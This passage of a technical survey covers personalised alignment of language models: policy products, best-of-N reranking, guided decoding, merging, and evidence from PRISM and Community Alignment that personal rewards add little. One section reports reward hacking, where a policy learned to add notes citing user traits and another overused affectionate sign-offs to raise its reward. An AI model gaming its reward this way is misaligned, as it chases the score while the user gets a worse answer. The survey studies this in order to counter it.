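For a user with weights $w$, the best policy under the usual KL penalty is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y;w)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to" and leaves out the normalising sum. With a low-rank reward, a developer can build this policy from a few others that all users share. Let $\pi_k$ be the best policy for feature $k$ alone, so that $\pi_k \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\phi_k/\beta}$. Raising each of these policies to the power of the user's weight and multiplying them gives

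$$\prod_k \pi_k^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\sum_k w_k}\; e^{\sum_k w_k \phi_k/\beta}$$

If the weights sum to one, the right side is the reference policy times $e^{r/\beta}$. After normalisation, the product is therefore exactly the user's ideal policy, and $K$ policies are enough to serve every user. (If the weights have a different sum, an extra factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\sum_k w_k}$ corrects for it.)

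This result holds for whole responses. But language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and multiplying the policies' probabilities for each token gives a different distribution. Suppose someone asks where to eat, and two policies each have a weight of one half. Each policy asks the same question about the person's budget half the time, and otherwise writes "Try" and names a restaurant. After "Try", the first policy names a Thai restaurant 90% of the time and an Italian one 10%, and the second does the reverse.

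For whole responses, the product is 0.5 for the question and $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.05} = 0.15$ for each restaurant, so the combined policy asks the question 62.5% of the time. Combining the policies token by token reduces this to 50%, because they agree about the first word and the calculation ignores their later disagreement about the restaurant. An exact method would multiply each token's probability by the sum of the product over all possible continuations, but that sum is usually intractable.

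Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, used GPT-2 to compare multiplying the probabilities of whole responses with multiplying probabilities token by token. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", to find people who are both. They then checked each product against the model's probabilities for a single prompt for someone who is both a physicist and an author. The correlation was 0.96 for the whole-response product but only 0.09 for the token-by-token product, which gave too much probability to vague endings like "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan".

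Chan and colleagues reduce the error with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly replaces those with low weights with copies of those with higher weights. The result converges to the exact product as the number of partial responses grows, but each additional one requires more computation.

### Choosing among several responses

Best-of-N reranking scores only whole responses. The developer samples $N$ responses from the reference policy, scores each with the user's reward and returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose $N = 4$ and the features are again detail and warmth. User 1 weights detail at 0.7 and warmth at 0.3, and user 2 weights them at 0.2 and 0.8.

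| Response | Detail | Warmth | Reward for user 1 | Reward for user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | **2.8** | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 1.2 | **3.2** |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

User 1 gets A and user 2 gets C. A shared reward with equal weights would give both of them B, lowering user 1's reward by 0.1 and user 2's by 1.0. The estimated weights needn't be very accurate, since A scores highest whenever the weight on detail is above 2/3 and C scores highest whenever it is below 0.4.

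Reranking also limits how far the output can drift from the reference policy. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that have a lower reward than the winner. If there are no ties, $u$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$, compared with 1 for a single random response. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 0.64 for $N = 4$, 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 3.17 for $N = 64$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general. The true divergence can be smaller, for example when the reference policy often repeats the same response. The bound depends only on $N$, so it is the same for every user.

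Soft best-of-N picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, user 1 would get A 73% of the time and B 27%, while user 2 would almost always get C. As $N$ grows, this rule approaches the ideal policy. According to *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026), its divergence from the reference policy never exceeds that of the ideal policy by more than $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The bound for ordinary best-of-N grows with $N$.

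### A small ranker that reuses the generator's work

Scoring many responses with a separate reward model can take as much compute as generating them. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, avoid most of this computation with a "factorized" ranking model. "Factorized" here means that the method separates scoring a text from processing it, and doesn't refer to user weights and features. The language model already processed the responses when it generated them, so a much smaller network can score them from the language model's internal activations.

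The ranker takes the generator's final-layer activations at the last token of each of three texts: the prompt, a summary of the user or a few items from their history, and the candidate response. A network with 2.8 million parameters turns these three vectors, each with 3,584 numbers, into a score. Because the user information is supplied as text, the developer doesn't have to fit any user parameters.

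The ranker is trained on overlap scores instead of comparisons. For each training prompt, the generator (Qwen2.5-7B) writes 64 responses, and the ranker learns to predict how much each one overlaps with a reference text for that user, such as a headline the user wrote. ROUGE-L measures this overlap, based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order.

On all nine datasets, picking the response with the highest actual ROUGE-L kept improving the result as $N$ rose to 64. The best of four general-purpose reward models, each at least about 2,500 times larger than the ranker, achieved at most 23% of this gain. The ranker beat all four on every dataset. A large reward model fine-tuned on the same data did better than the ranker, but a 30-million-parameter version of the ranker achieved 45% to 94% of the large model's gain.

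Ma and colleagues compared the ranker with personalised reward models on XRec, where the task is to explain why a product or place suits a user. They built each user's comparisons from up to eight earlier interactions, treating the response with the higher ROUGE-L as preferred. Each method then chose from the same 64 responses. The table shows the average ROUGE-L of the chosen responses.

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
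|---|---|---|---|
| Group Preference Optimization | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Small ranker | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

Group Preference Optimization did best, the ranker matched VPL, and SynthesizeMe did little better than choosing at random. But these differences are almost no evidence of how well the methods infer preferences. When Ma and colleagues replaced each user's fitted parameters or context set with another user's, the trained methods' scores changed by at most 0.0008. Group Preference Optimization led the ranker by about 0.005, so its lead can't have come mainly from inferring the user's preferences better. The generator's prompt included the user's profile, so all 64 candidates already reflected it. The ranking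 methods apparently learned only which candidates looked most like a reference text.

ROUGE-L measures how closely a response's wording matches the reference, not whether the user would prefer it. A good paraphrase scores badly, and a text that someone wrote is evidence of how they write rather than of what they like to read. Ma and colleagues also scored the chosen responses with BLEU, another measure of overlap, and the ranker still beat the general-purpose reward models on every dataset. The two measures agree on the best candidate in only 12% to 37% of cases, so the ranker had learned more than patterns specific to ROUGE-L. Both measures still depend on shared wording, and the experiments included no human judges.

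### Steering each token

Reranking generates $N$ responses and keeps one, whereas guided decoding produces a single response, using the user's reward to adjust the token probabilities during generation.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, describe each user by weights on attributes such as "emotional" and "concise". To score a response on an attribute, Drift uses a small language model with two different prompts. Prompt $s_k$ tells the model that it is, for example, a concise AI assistant, and prompt $s_0$ only that it is an AI assistant. The feature is the difference in log-probability:

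$$\phi_k(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{small}}(y \mid x, s_k) - \log \pi_{\text{small}}(y \mid x, s_0)$$

The user's weights are proportional to $\sum_j d_j$, the total feature difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Computing this sum needs no training, so a developer can try many attributes. Logistic regression gives weights in the same direction when the penalty on large weights is very strong, because every predicted probability is then close to one half.

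The estimate is stable but crude. In the earlier example with five comparisons, the differences add up to 5 for detail and 1 for warmth, so warmth gets a fifth of the weight of detail. The user's third choice implied that warmth should get more than a third of the weight of detail, so these weights rank that pair wrongly.

Drift starts with 41 attributes, keeps the seven with the largest weights, and draws each token $t$ with probability

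$$\pi(t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(t) \prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}(t \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(t \mid s_0)}\right)^{w_k/\beta}$$

If the "concise" prompt makes the small model four times as likely to write a token, and $w_k/\beta$ is 0.5, the token's relative probability in the large model doubles. Because this method multiplies probabilities token by token, it has the inaccuracy described above. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens.

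Kim and colleagues tested Drift on personas simulated by GPT-4, using 100 comparisons per persona. A reward model trained on thousands of the same persona's choices rated Drift's responses above those of an unmodified Llama-8B 61% of the time, compared with 53% for both DPO and best-of-10. The best-of-10 baseline used a reward model trained from scratch on the same 100 comparisons, so its low score may reflect a poor reward model rather than a weakness of reranking. Drift also raised the average entropy of the next token from 0.27 to 0.63 bits, which makes unreliable words more likely.

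*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a reward model for guided decoding. Its reward is a log ratio of two policies, as in DPO. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so each token gets a share of the reward. At each step, PAD takes the ten most likely tokens, adds each one's share, weighted for the user, to its log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. The weights come from a written preference such as "expert" or "humor", not from comparisons.

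Ma and colleagues' ranker can also steer decoding. It intervenes only when the generator is uncertain about the next token, and this worked about as well as reranking one to four samples. But the results barely changed when the ranker intervened much less often, so some of the benefit may come from taking the most likely token at each step, which this version does anyway, rather than from the steering.

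### Combining policies or their parameters

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces multi-objective decoding (MOD), which applies the product rule to policies trained separately for goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. At each step, MOD runs every policy and picks the token with the highest weighted product.

Averaging the policies' parameters, $\theta = \sum_k w_k \theta_k$, takes less computation because only the resulting network has to be run. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced this for user preferences in *Personalized Soups*. They trained one policy for each side of three preferences (simple or expert, concise or informative, friendly or unfriendly) and merged three policies at a time to cover all eight combinations. The number of policies saved grows quickly with the number of preferences.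 Merging would need only 20 policies for the ten yes-or-no preferences that gave 1,024 user types in the discussion of EM-DPO.

However, averaging parameters isn't the same as multiplying policies, because a network's output isn't linear in its parameters. Suppose part of a network multiplies two parameters. The pairs (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give 4, but their average is (0, 0), which gives 0. Shi and colleagues point out that attention layers can have this problem, and prove that merging can't always reach the best policy for a mixed reward. In practice, policies fine-tuned from the same model usually stay close enough for merging to work reasonably well. With three equally weighted goals, MOD achieved 12.8% more reward than merging.

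Jang and colleagues compared merging with a single policy trained on all eight preference combinations, with the user's preferences given in its prompt. When GPT-4 judged, the merged policies won 55.2% of comparisons on average against five other methods, and the single policy won 52.5%. With human judges, the single policy did better, winning 58.7% compared with 55.3% for the merged policies. When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead, ordinary RLHF did best.

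Chen and colleagues compared PAD with several of these methods, asking for responses that were helpful, harmless and humorous at once:

| Method | GPT-4 prefers it to the original model | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.32 |
| Preferences in the prompt | 76% | 0.18 |
| Personalized Soups | 81% | −0.09 |
| MOD | 74% | 0.74 |
| PAD | 78% | 0.85 |

GPT-4 ranked merging first, while the reward models ranked it below the original model, so the best method depends on the judge. Stating the preferences in the prompt came within five points of the best result in GPT-4's evaluation. The experiments with PAD, MOD and Personalized Soups all specified the preferences in advance, so they don't show how well these methods work with weights inferred from a few choices.

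Inferred weights can also be negative, which is risky when the weight applies to a policy trained to be safe. When Shi and colleagues gave a helpful policy a weight of 5 and a safe one a weight of −4, the harmlessness score fell to −14.9, from −8.3 for the helpful policy alone. Personalisation can make a model less safe in other ways too, but a developer could prevent this one by fixing the weight on safety for everyone.

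### Memory, time and storage

None of these methods stores much for each user. They differ mainly in what the developer must load and run.

| Method | Stored for each user | Loaded besides the main model | Work for one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with a reward model | A few weights | A reward model | Generate and score $N$ responses |
| Best-of-N with the small ranker | Profile text | 2.8 million parameters | Generate $N$ responses, with almost free scoring |
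| Drift | Seven weights | A small language model | One response, with eight runs of the small model per token |
| PAD | A written preference | A second large model | One response, in about twice the usual time |
| MOD | $K$ weights | $K$ policies instead of one | One response, with $K$ runs per token |
| Merging | $K$ weights | Nothing extra once merged | One ordinary response |

In tests by Chen and colleagues on a single high-end GPU, PAD took 256 seconds, compared with 120 for ordinary decoding and 1,250 for best-of-10. PAD also doubled memory use from 17 to 34 gigabytes. Ma and colleagues measured 0.65 seconds to generate 64 short responses and 2.4 seconds to score them with a large reward model. Their ranker took 0.13 seconds, nearly all of it spent recomputing activations that a better implementation would store during generation. Generating long responses took about 11 seconds, so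 reranking them would be slow even if scoring took no time.

Merging is fastest for one user but awkward for many, since each mix of weights needs its own merged network. MOD can serve different mixes from the same policies, and can save memory by storing each policy as a small set of changes to a shared model. A policy conditioned on a user vector, such as NP-DPO with its activation multipliers, needs neither separate merged networks nor multiple policies, but it requires personalised training first.

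### Selecting for errors in the reward

All these methods have a setting for how strongly they optimise the user's reward, such as $N$ in reranking or $1/\beta$ in guided decoding. A higher setting finds better responses if the reward is accurate, but otherwise it also favours responses with mistakenly high rewards, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Suppose that user 1's true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, not the estimated 0.7 and 0.3. The estimated reward is then 0.4 too high for A and 0.1 too high for B. The true rewards are 2.4 and 2.6, so B is the better response, but reranking returns A. A larger pool would probably include responses with even more detail and less warmth, whose rewards would be overestimated by even more.

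Rare flaws can do more damage. Suppose that one response in 100 triggers an error in the reward model, so that it always gets the highest score but has a true reward of −5. The model scores all other responses correctly, and their rewards follow a standard normal distribution. As $N$ grows, the estimated reward of the selected response rises, but its average true reward is 0.9 for $N = 8$, 0.8 for $N = 16$ and −1.1 for $N = 64$, because a pool of 64 contains a flawed response almost half the time.

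A reward model in this example would rank nearly all random pairs correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good results once a developer optimises the reward. Most of the evidence for personalised reward models is this kind of accuracy.

The problem has already appeared in training. In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy trained on a personalised Bradley-Terry reward learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits, which raised its score much more than it improved the answer. The remedy was a reward model that writes a critique before scoring.

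*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar failure with a pooled reward based on users' "love" reactions. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% because affectionate sign-offs had often received these reactions. When the reward had less weight, the share was 2.0% and the model didn't repeat the phrase excessively.

Cai and colleagues note that personal rewards are especially vulnerable because they rest on so little data. They suggest regularising personal rewards and combining them with a shared safety model. One way to regularise them is to shrink each user's weights towards the shared ones. In the example with four responses, moving both users halfway to equal weights changes user 1's weight on detail from 0.7 to 0.6 and user 2's from 0.2 to 0.35. User 1 now gets B, while user 2 still gets C.

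Another option is to penalise uncertainty. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the common approach of training several reward models and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty. With a low-rank reward, the developer can calculate the uncertainty from that in the weights. If the weight on detail has a standard error of 0.2 and the weights sum to one, the standard errors of the rewards are 0.8 for A and C, 0.2 for B and zero for D. Subtracting one standard error from each reward again selects B for user 1 and C for user 2. Both remedies make the responses less personal, but in this example they change only the choice that was nearly a tie.

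A developer can also limit the strength of selection directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for the selection rules it studies, the expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. Its method, HedgeTune, finds the peak but needs some true rewards for calibration. For a personal reward, these true rewards would have to come from the user, who has supplied only a few comparisons. Calibrating one setting on many users would be more practical, though the setting would suit some users better than others.

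*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a selection rule whose performance doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. The rule replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster when a policy favours responses that are rare under the reference policy. The best policy then raises a response's probability linearly rather than exponentially with its reward, so one inflated reward has less influence. In tests on school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-N eventually lost accuracy as $N$ increased, but the new rule didn't.

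No selection rule can fully make up for a bad reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method falls short of a better policy $\pi^*$ by at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. $C$ is large when the reference policy rarely writes what $\pi^*$ would. Users with unusual tastes are therefore the hardest to serve by selection, although they have the most to gain from personalisation. If a user's favourite kind of response makes up 1% of what the reference policy writes, a policy that always gives that kind has a $C$ of at least 100, so the unavoidable loss can be as large as 2.5 times the reward model's typical error.

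## Tests on real people's choices in PRISM and Community Alignment

Researchers build simulated users to differ, but real people may agree more, or may differ in ways that a few comparisons don't reveal. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, link real people's choices to anonymous IDs, so researchers can measure how much a personal reward adds to a shared one. In the most direct test so far, a personal reward added nothing measurable on either dataset.

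### What people compared

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and asked each to have six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about their values and two on a controversial topic. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated the opening responses of up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, and participants rated two of its responses at each later turn.

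These later pairs give less information about taste, because two responses from one model are more alike and received closer ratings. The models' instructions to stay within 50 words also left little room for differences in length or detail. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's judgements, and that their sample skews white, Western and educated.

Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, covers fewer countries than PRISM but has more than three times as many comparisons per person. Annotators picked their favourite of four responses. In the opening turn, a language model instructed to make its responses diverse wrote three of the four together, and the fourth was an ordinary response.

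| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 (by birth) | 5 (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) |
| Comparisons, counting each set of responses once | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts with at least 10 annotators | None | 2,582 |

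The instruction to vary the responses matters because a model's ordinary responses are very similar. In a separate survey, 15,000 people in the same five countries chose between responses that the researchers had selected to express opposing values. The English responses of 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of these people. On average, four ordinary responses from one model included at least one with traditional values 15% of the time, compared with 60% when the model was told to vary them.

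PRISM has the same weakness. Like training on the ordinary response pairs described earlier, training on PRISM's original responses did little to make models favour a chosen value, even though 21 different models wrote those responses. People with very different values could therefore make similar choices in PRISM because there was so little in the responses to disagree about.

### A shared part and a personal part

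Reward Basis Decomposition, from Eldagla and colleagues, is a low-rank reward model that splits each user's weights into a shared vector and a personal deviation:

$$r(x,y;u) = (\bar w + \delta_u)^\top \phi(x,y), \qquad \phi(x,y) = V^\top e(x,y)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is an embedding from a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model. Training fits the matrix $V$, the shared weights $\bar w$ and a deviation $\delta_u$ for each user $u$. Setting every deviation to zero gives all users the same reward function, so the resulting change in accuracy measures how much the deviations contribute.

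The comparisons alone don't determine this split. We could add any vector to $\bar w$ and subtract it from every deviation without changing a single reward. Two penalties in the training loss settle the matter:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\,\|V\bar w\|^2 + \lambda_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[\|V\delta_u\|^2\big]$$

After tuning, $\lambda_\delta$ was 10 and $\lambda_{\text{pop}}$ only 0.01, which pushes whatever users have in common into the shared part.

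For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 people who had made enough choices in English, with a median of 225 pairs each. The frozen reward model ranked 64.0% of held-out pairs correctly, and Reward Basis Decomposition was 3.0 points more accurate. All of this gain came from the shared part. Removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across runs. Changing or removing the penalty on the deviations made no difference. The deviations also did not help for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

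The results on PRISM were similar. The shared part was 63.3% accurate, compared with 59.0% for the frozen reward model, but a reward fitted to the user predicted that user's choices no better than a reward fitted to someone else.

Eldagla and colleagues also trained on 140 of the Community Alignment users and adapted the model to the other 60. They kept the features and shared weights fixed and fitted only each new user's deviation.

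| Pairs from the new user | Shared part only | With a personal part | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss of 1.2 points with five pairs could be due to chance, since it is about as large as the standard deviation across the three runs. But adaptation didn't help at any context set size.

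### Planting preferences to check the method

A method that couldn't detect personal preferences would produce the same null result, so Eldagla and colleagues checked whether theirs could find preferences they had planted. They first simulated 60 users who liked or disliked different combinations of ten qualities. On one split of the data, a single shared reward was 52% accurate and the users' own fitted rewards were 91% accurate. Averaged over four runs, a user's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, compared with about zero on the real data.

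The other control used PRISM's real response pairs. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction in the embedding space, removed any existing preference along it and added an artificial one that pointed in opposite directions for two groups of users. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the artificial preference to 83% with it. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a strong preference of this kind.

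However, the planted preference was very strong, at half the median distance between two responses' embeddings. In 4,096 dimensions, a difference between embeddings with no favoured direction would typically have a component of only 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so the added signal was about 32 times as large. The results include no strength between zero and this one, so they don't show how weak a preference the method could detect.

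### The formatting error in LoRe's code

As a baseline, Eldagla and colleagues ran the public code for LoRe, the low-rank method with non-negative weights, and found an error in its data preparation. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so when a template converted both into model input, only the rejected response appeared inside brackets and quotation marks. The reward model could then identify the rejected response by its punctuation, without learning anything about preferences.

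Correcting the error cut LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the frozen reward model. On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe scored 3.2 points lower than the frozen model. LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only about 61% of the test pairs, so it had largely memorised the training data.

The held-out pairs couldn't expose the formatting error because they had the same brackets. A score of 98% should still have raised suspicion, since people aren't that consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

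These repeats imply a rough limit on how well any model could predict a person's choices. If someone picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, two independent choices agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This equals 68% at $p = 0.8$, so if all comparisons were equally uncertain, a perfect model of each person would be 80% accurate. But 68% agreement could also arise if people were certain about 36% of comparisons and indifferent about the rest, and a perfect model would then be only 68% accurate. The limit lies between 68% and 80%. The sample is tiny, and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change, but better data is very unlikely to raise the limit to 98%.

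Two quick tests would have caught the problem. One is to replace every response with the same word before formatting, so that any accuracy above 50% must come from the formatting. The other is to score each user with another user's weights. Accuracy would have stayed near 98%, showing that it did not depend on the individual user.

### Three explanations for the null result

People may agree about most of what these datasets contain. When PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities out of 100, factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89 with little spread. Opinions varied much more about whether a model should share the user's values. A shared reward can also capture some differences between people through their prompts, because pooled training can learn what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to prefer, as Kirk and colleagues point out in *PRISM-X*.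 The personal part then measures only the remaining differences.

People probably have some lasting preferences. When 530 PRISM participants returned after two years, 92% agreed that their original description of how an AI should behave still reflected what they wanted. But these preferences may be widely shared, or may seldom determine which of two short responses someone chooses.

Another explanation is that each person's data was too sparse or too noisy. The 225 pairs per person in Community Alignment overstate the evidence, because choosing one response over three others yields three pairs, so 225 pairs could represent as few as 75 decisions. In the test with new users, the losses were smaller with 25 or 50 pairs than with five or ten, as we would expect if the personal part were mostly fitting noise. But the people with the most data gained nothing either, so any preference hidden by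 noise must be fairly weak.

The frozen embeddings could also lack the information that distinguishes people. They come from a reward model trained on pooled choices, and Barreto and colleagues found that refitting the last layer of such a model to each user didn't help. The controls can't rule this out, because the preferences planted in both lie in the same embedding space that the method searches.

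Training the whole language model with user IDs avoids this limitation, as P-DPO did in *PRISM-X*. Participants rated their conversations with it 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with pooled DPO, a small difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When they ranked the models afterwards, there was no significant difference in how often each came first. Participants didn't try a model with another person's tokens, so it is uncertain whether the gain in ratings came from matching the individual.

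Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from one set of embeddings and two datasets. They accept that weaker preferences, or preferences encoded differently, may exist. Even in simulation, the method matched only about half of the users to the preferences they had been assigned. Using only English data also excluded most of Community Alignment, and probably much of the variation between countries.

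### Gains on SynthesizeMe's benchmark

Other benchmarks seem more favourable to personalisation. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* presents a benchmark of real choices by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. It includes only people with at least five preference pairs, prompts that GPT-4o-mini classified as suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language models' judgements differed most.

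These results are for an 8-billion-parameter model. The reward models' 95% confidence intervals are mostly about ±5 to 6 points on Chatbot Arena and ±2 points or less on PRISM.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no user information | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Same judge with a persona and the user's past choices | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 56.7% | 56.5% |
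| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled reward model with personas and past choices | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The pooled reward model beat all three earlier personalised models by a wide margin, but it had the advantage of training on the full datasets before filtering. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in whether the model received information about the user. That information raised accuracy by 1.4 points on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by about as much on PRISM, and both changes are within the margin of error.

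The judge improved more, by 7.9 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.4 on PRISM. But an untrained judge can also learn from a few past choices what people on the site generally like, which a pooled reward model has already learned. Giving the judge another user's choices would separate this effect from learning the user's own preferences. The filtering also leaves the judge more room to improve, because it keeps pairs on which language models disagree. These pairs are hard for a language model to judge, so the judge starts close to 50%, but people don't necessarily disagree about them.

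### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from people with a history of earlier questions. Each question has a rubric listing about five things the person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it, and the benchmark treats the first as the user's choice. It therefore tests whether a reward model can recognise a response written to suit someone, not whether it can predict which response that person would pick.

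Five annotators confirmed that the responses differed as intended. On a five-point scale for following the rubric, the chosen responses averaged about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. But the rejected responses were also somewhat less helpful in general, scoring 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0. This helps explain why the best reward model reached 75.9% accuracy in one subject area without any information about the user. Even a simple classifier that used only style features, such as the frequency of common function words, was up to 65% accurate. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for this benchmark.

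Ma and colleagues compared five methods with and without user profiles in three subject areas. Profiles raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller pooled model without profiles scored 69% to 71%, higher than any of these methods scored with profiles in the same subject area.

Gemini-3-Flash was 98% to 99% accurate when it received the rubric itself, and Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models have much room to improve. But the responses were written using the same rubrics, so a near-perfect score was expected. The score doesn't show how much of a rubric anyone could infer from a person's earlier questions.

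### A comparison of eight methods, and the loss of safety

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. Two have simulated users, and the third consists of Reddit summaries judged by five real annotators.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which any user disagreed | Pairs on which at least 30% opposed the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% |
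| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 27% |

Methods differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed. On the Reddit summaries, nearly all the methods, including pooled training, performed about equally well. Each annotator agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, though the majority included that annotator's own vote. Five annotators following the same instructions can't show how much a broad population would disagree, but the methods' similar performance is consistent with the small gains on PRISM.

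Dong and colleagues also tested whether personalisation makes a reward model less accurate on safety and reasoning. They started with a model that already performed well on both and fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's choices. They then tested the copies on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is clearly better or safer. Accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% with simulated users but barely changed with the real annotators.

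These figures measure how reward models rank responses, not how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. They come from separate models for each user, so a method with shared features might not lose as much. Fine-tuning on almost any narrow dataset can undo earlier training, so a comparison with a copy fine-tuned on everyone's pooled choices would show how much of the loss comes from personalisation itself.

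### Why simulated users overstate the gain

Simulated and real users give different results because of how researchers build the simulations. If two equally common types of user disagree on a share $q$ of pairs, personalisation can raise accuracy by at most $q/2$, as in the analysis of NP-BTL. If users pick their usual favourite only with probability $p$, this limit falls to $q\,(p - \frac{1}{2})$.

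| Setting | Conflicting pairs | Consistency | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, only conflicting pairs | 100% | 100% | 50 points |
| Simulated users, ordinary pairs | 25% | 100% | 12.5 points |
| Noisy users, ordinary pairs | 25% | 80% | 7.5 points |
| Same, with the user's type inferred correctly 75% of the time | 25% | 80% | 3.8 points |

The shares in the lower rows are illustrative, but they show how a method could gain dozens of points in a filtered simulation and only a few on real choices. Unequal groups reduce the gain further, because a pooled model already predicts the majority's choices well. Simulated users may also be easier to model than real people, because they have only a few distinct types or because their rewards have the mathematical form that the method under test assumes.

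Language models that simulate real people can also misjudge their preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the same four conversations that the participant had ranked. It identified the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

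When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, its accuracy fell to 32.3%. It ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time. Human participants showed only a slight preference for the last position. The simulated users' conversations were also much more similar to one another than real people's were.

Both kinds of simulation still recovered the broad ranking of the four models, placing the two fine-tuned models above the other two. But when GPT-4o judged the participants' conversations, it ranked pooled DPO above P-DPO, reversing the small difference the experiment was designed to measure. Newer simulators may do better, since this one used an older model and a simple prompt.

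### What a fair test would need

The most important baseline is a reward model shared by all users, with the same features, training data and tuning as the personalised one. Many published gains are instead measured against an untrained model. FSPO's study with participants, for example, had no baseline trained on pooled preferences.

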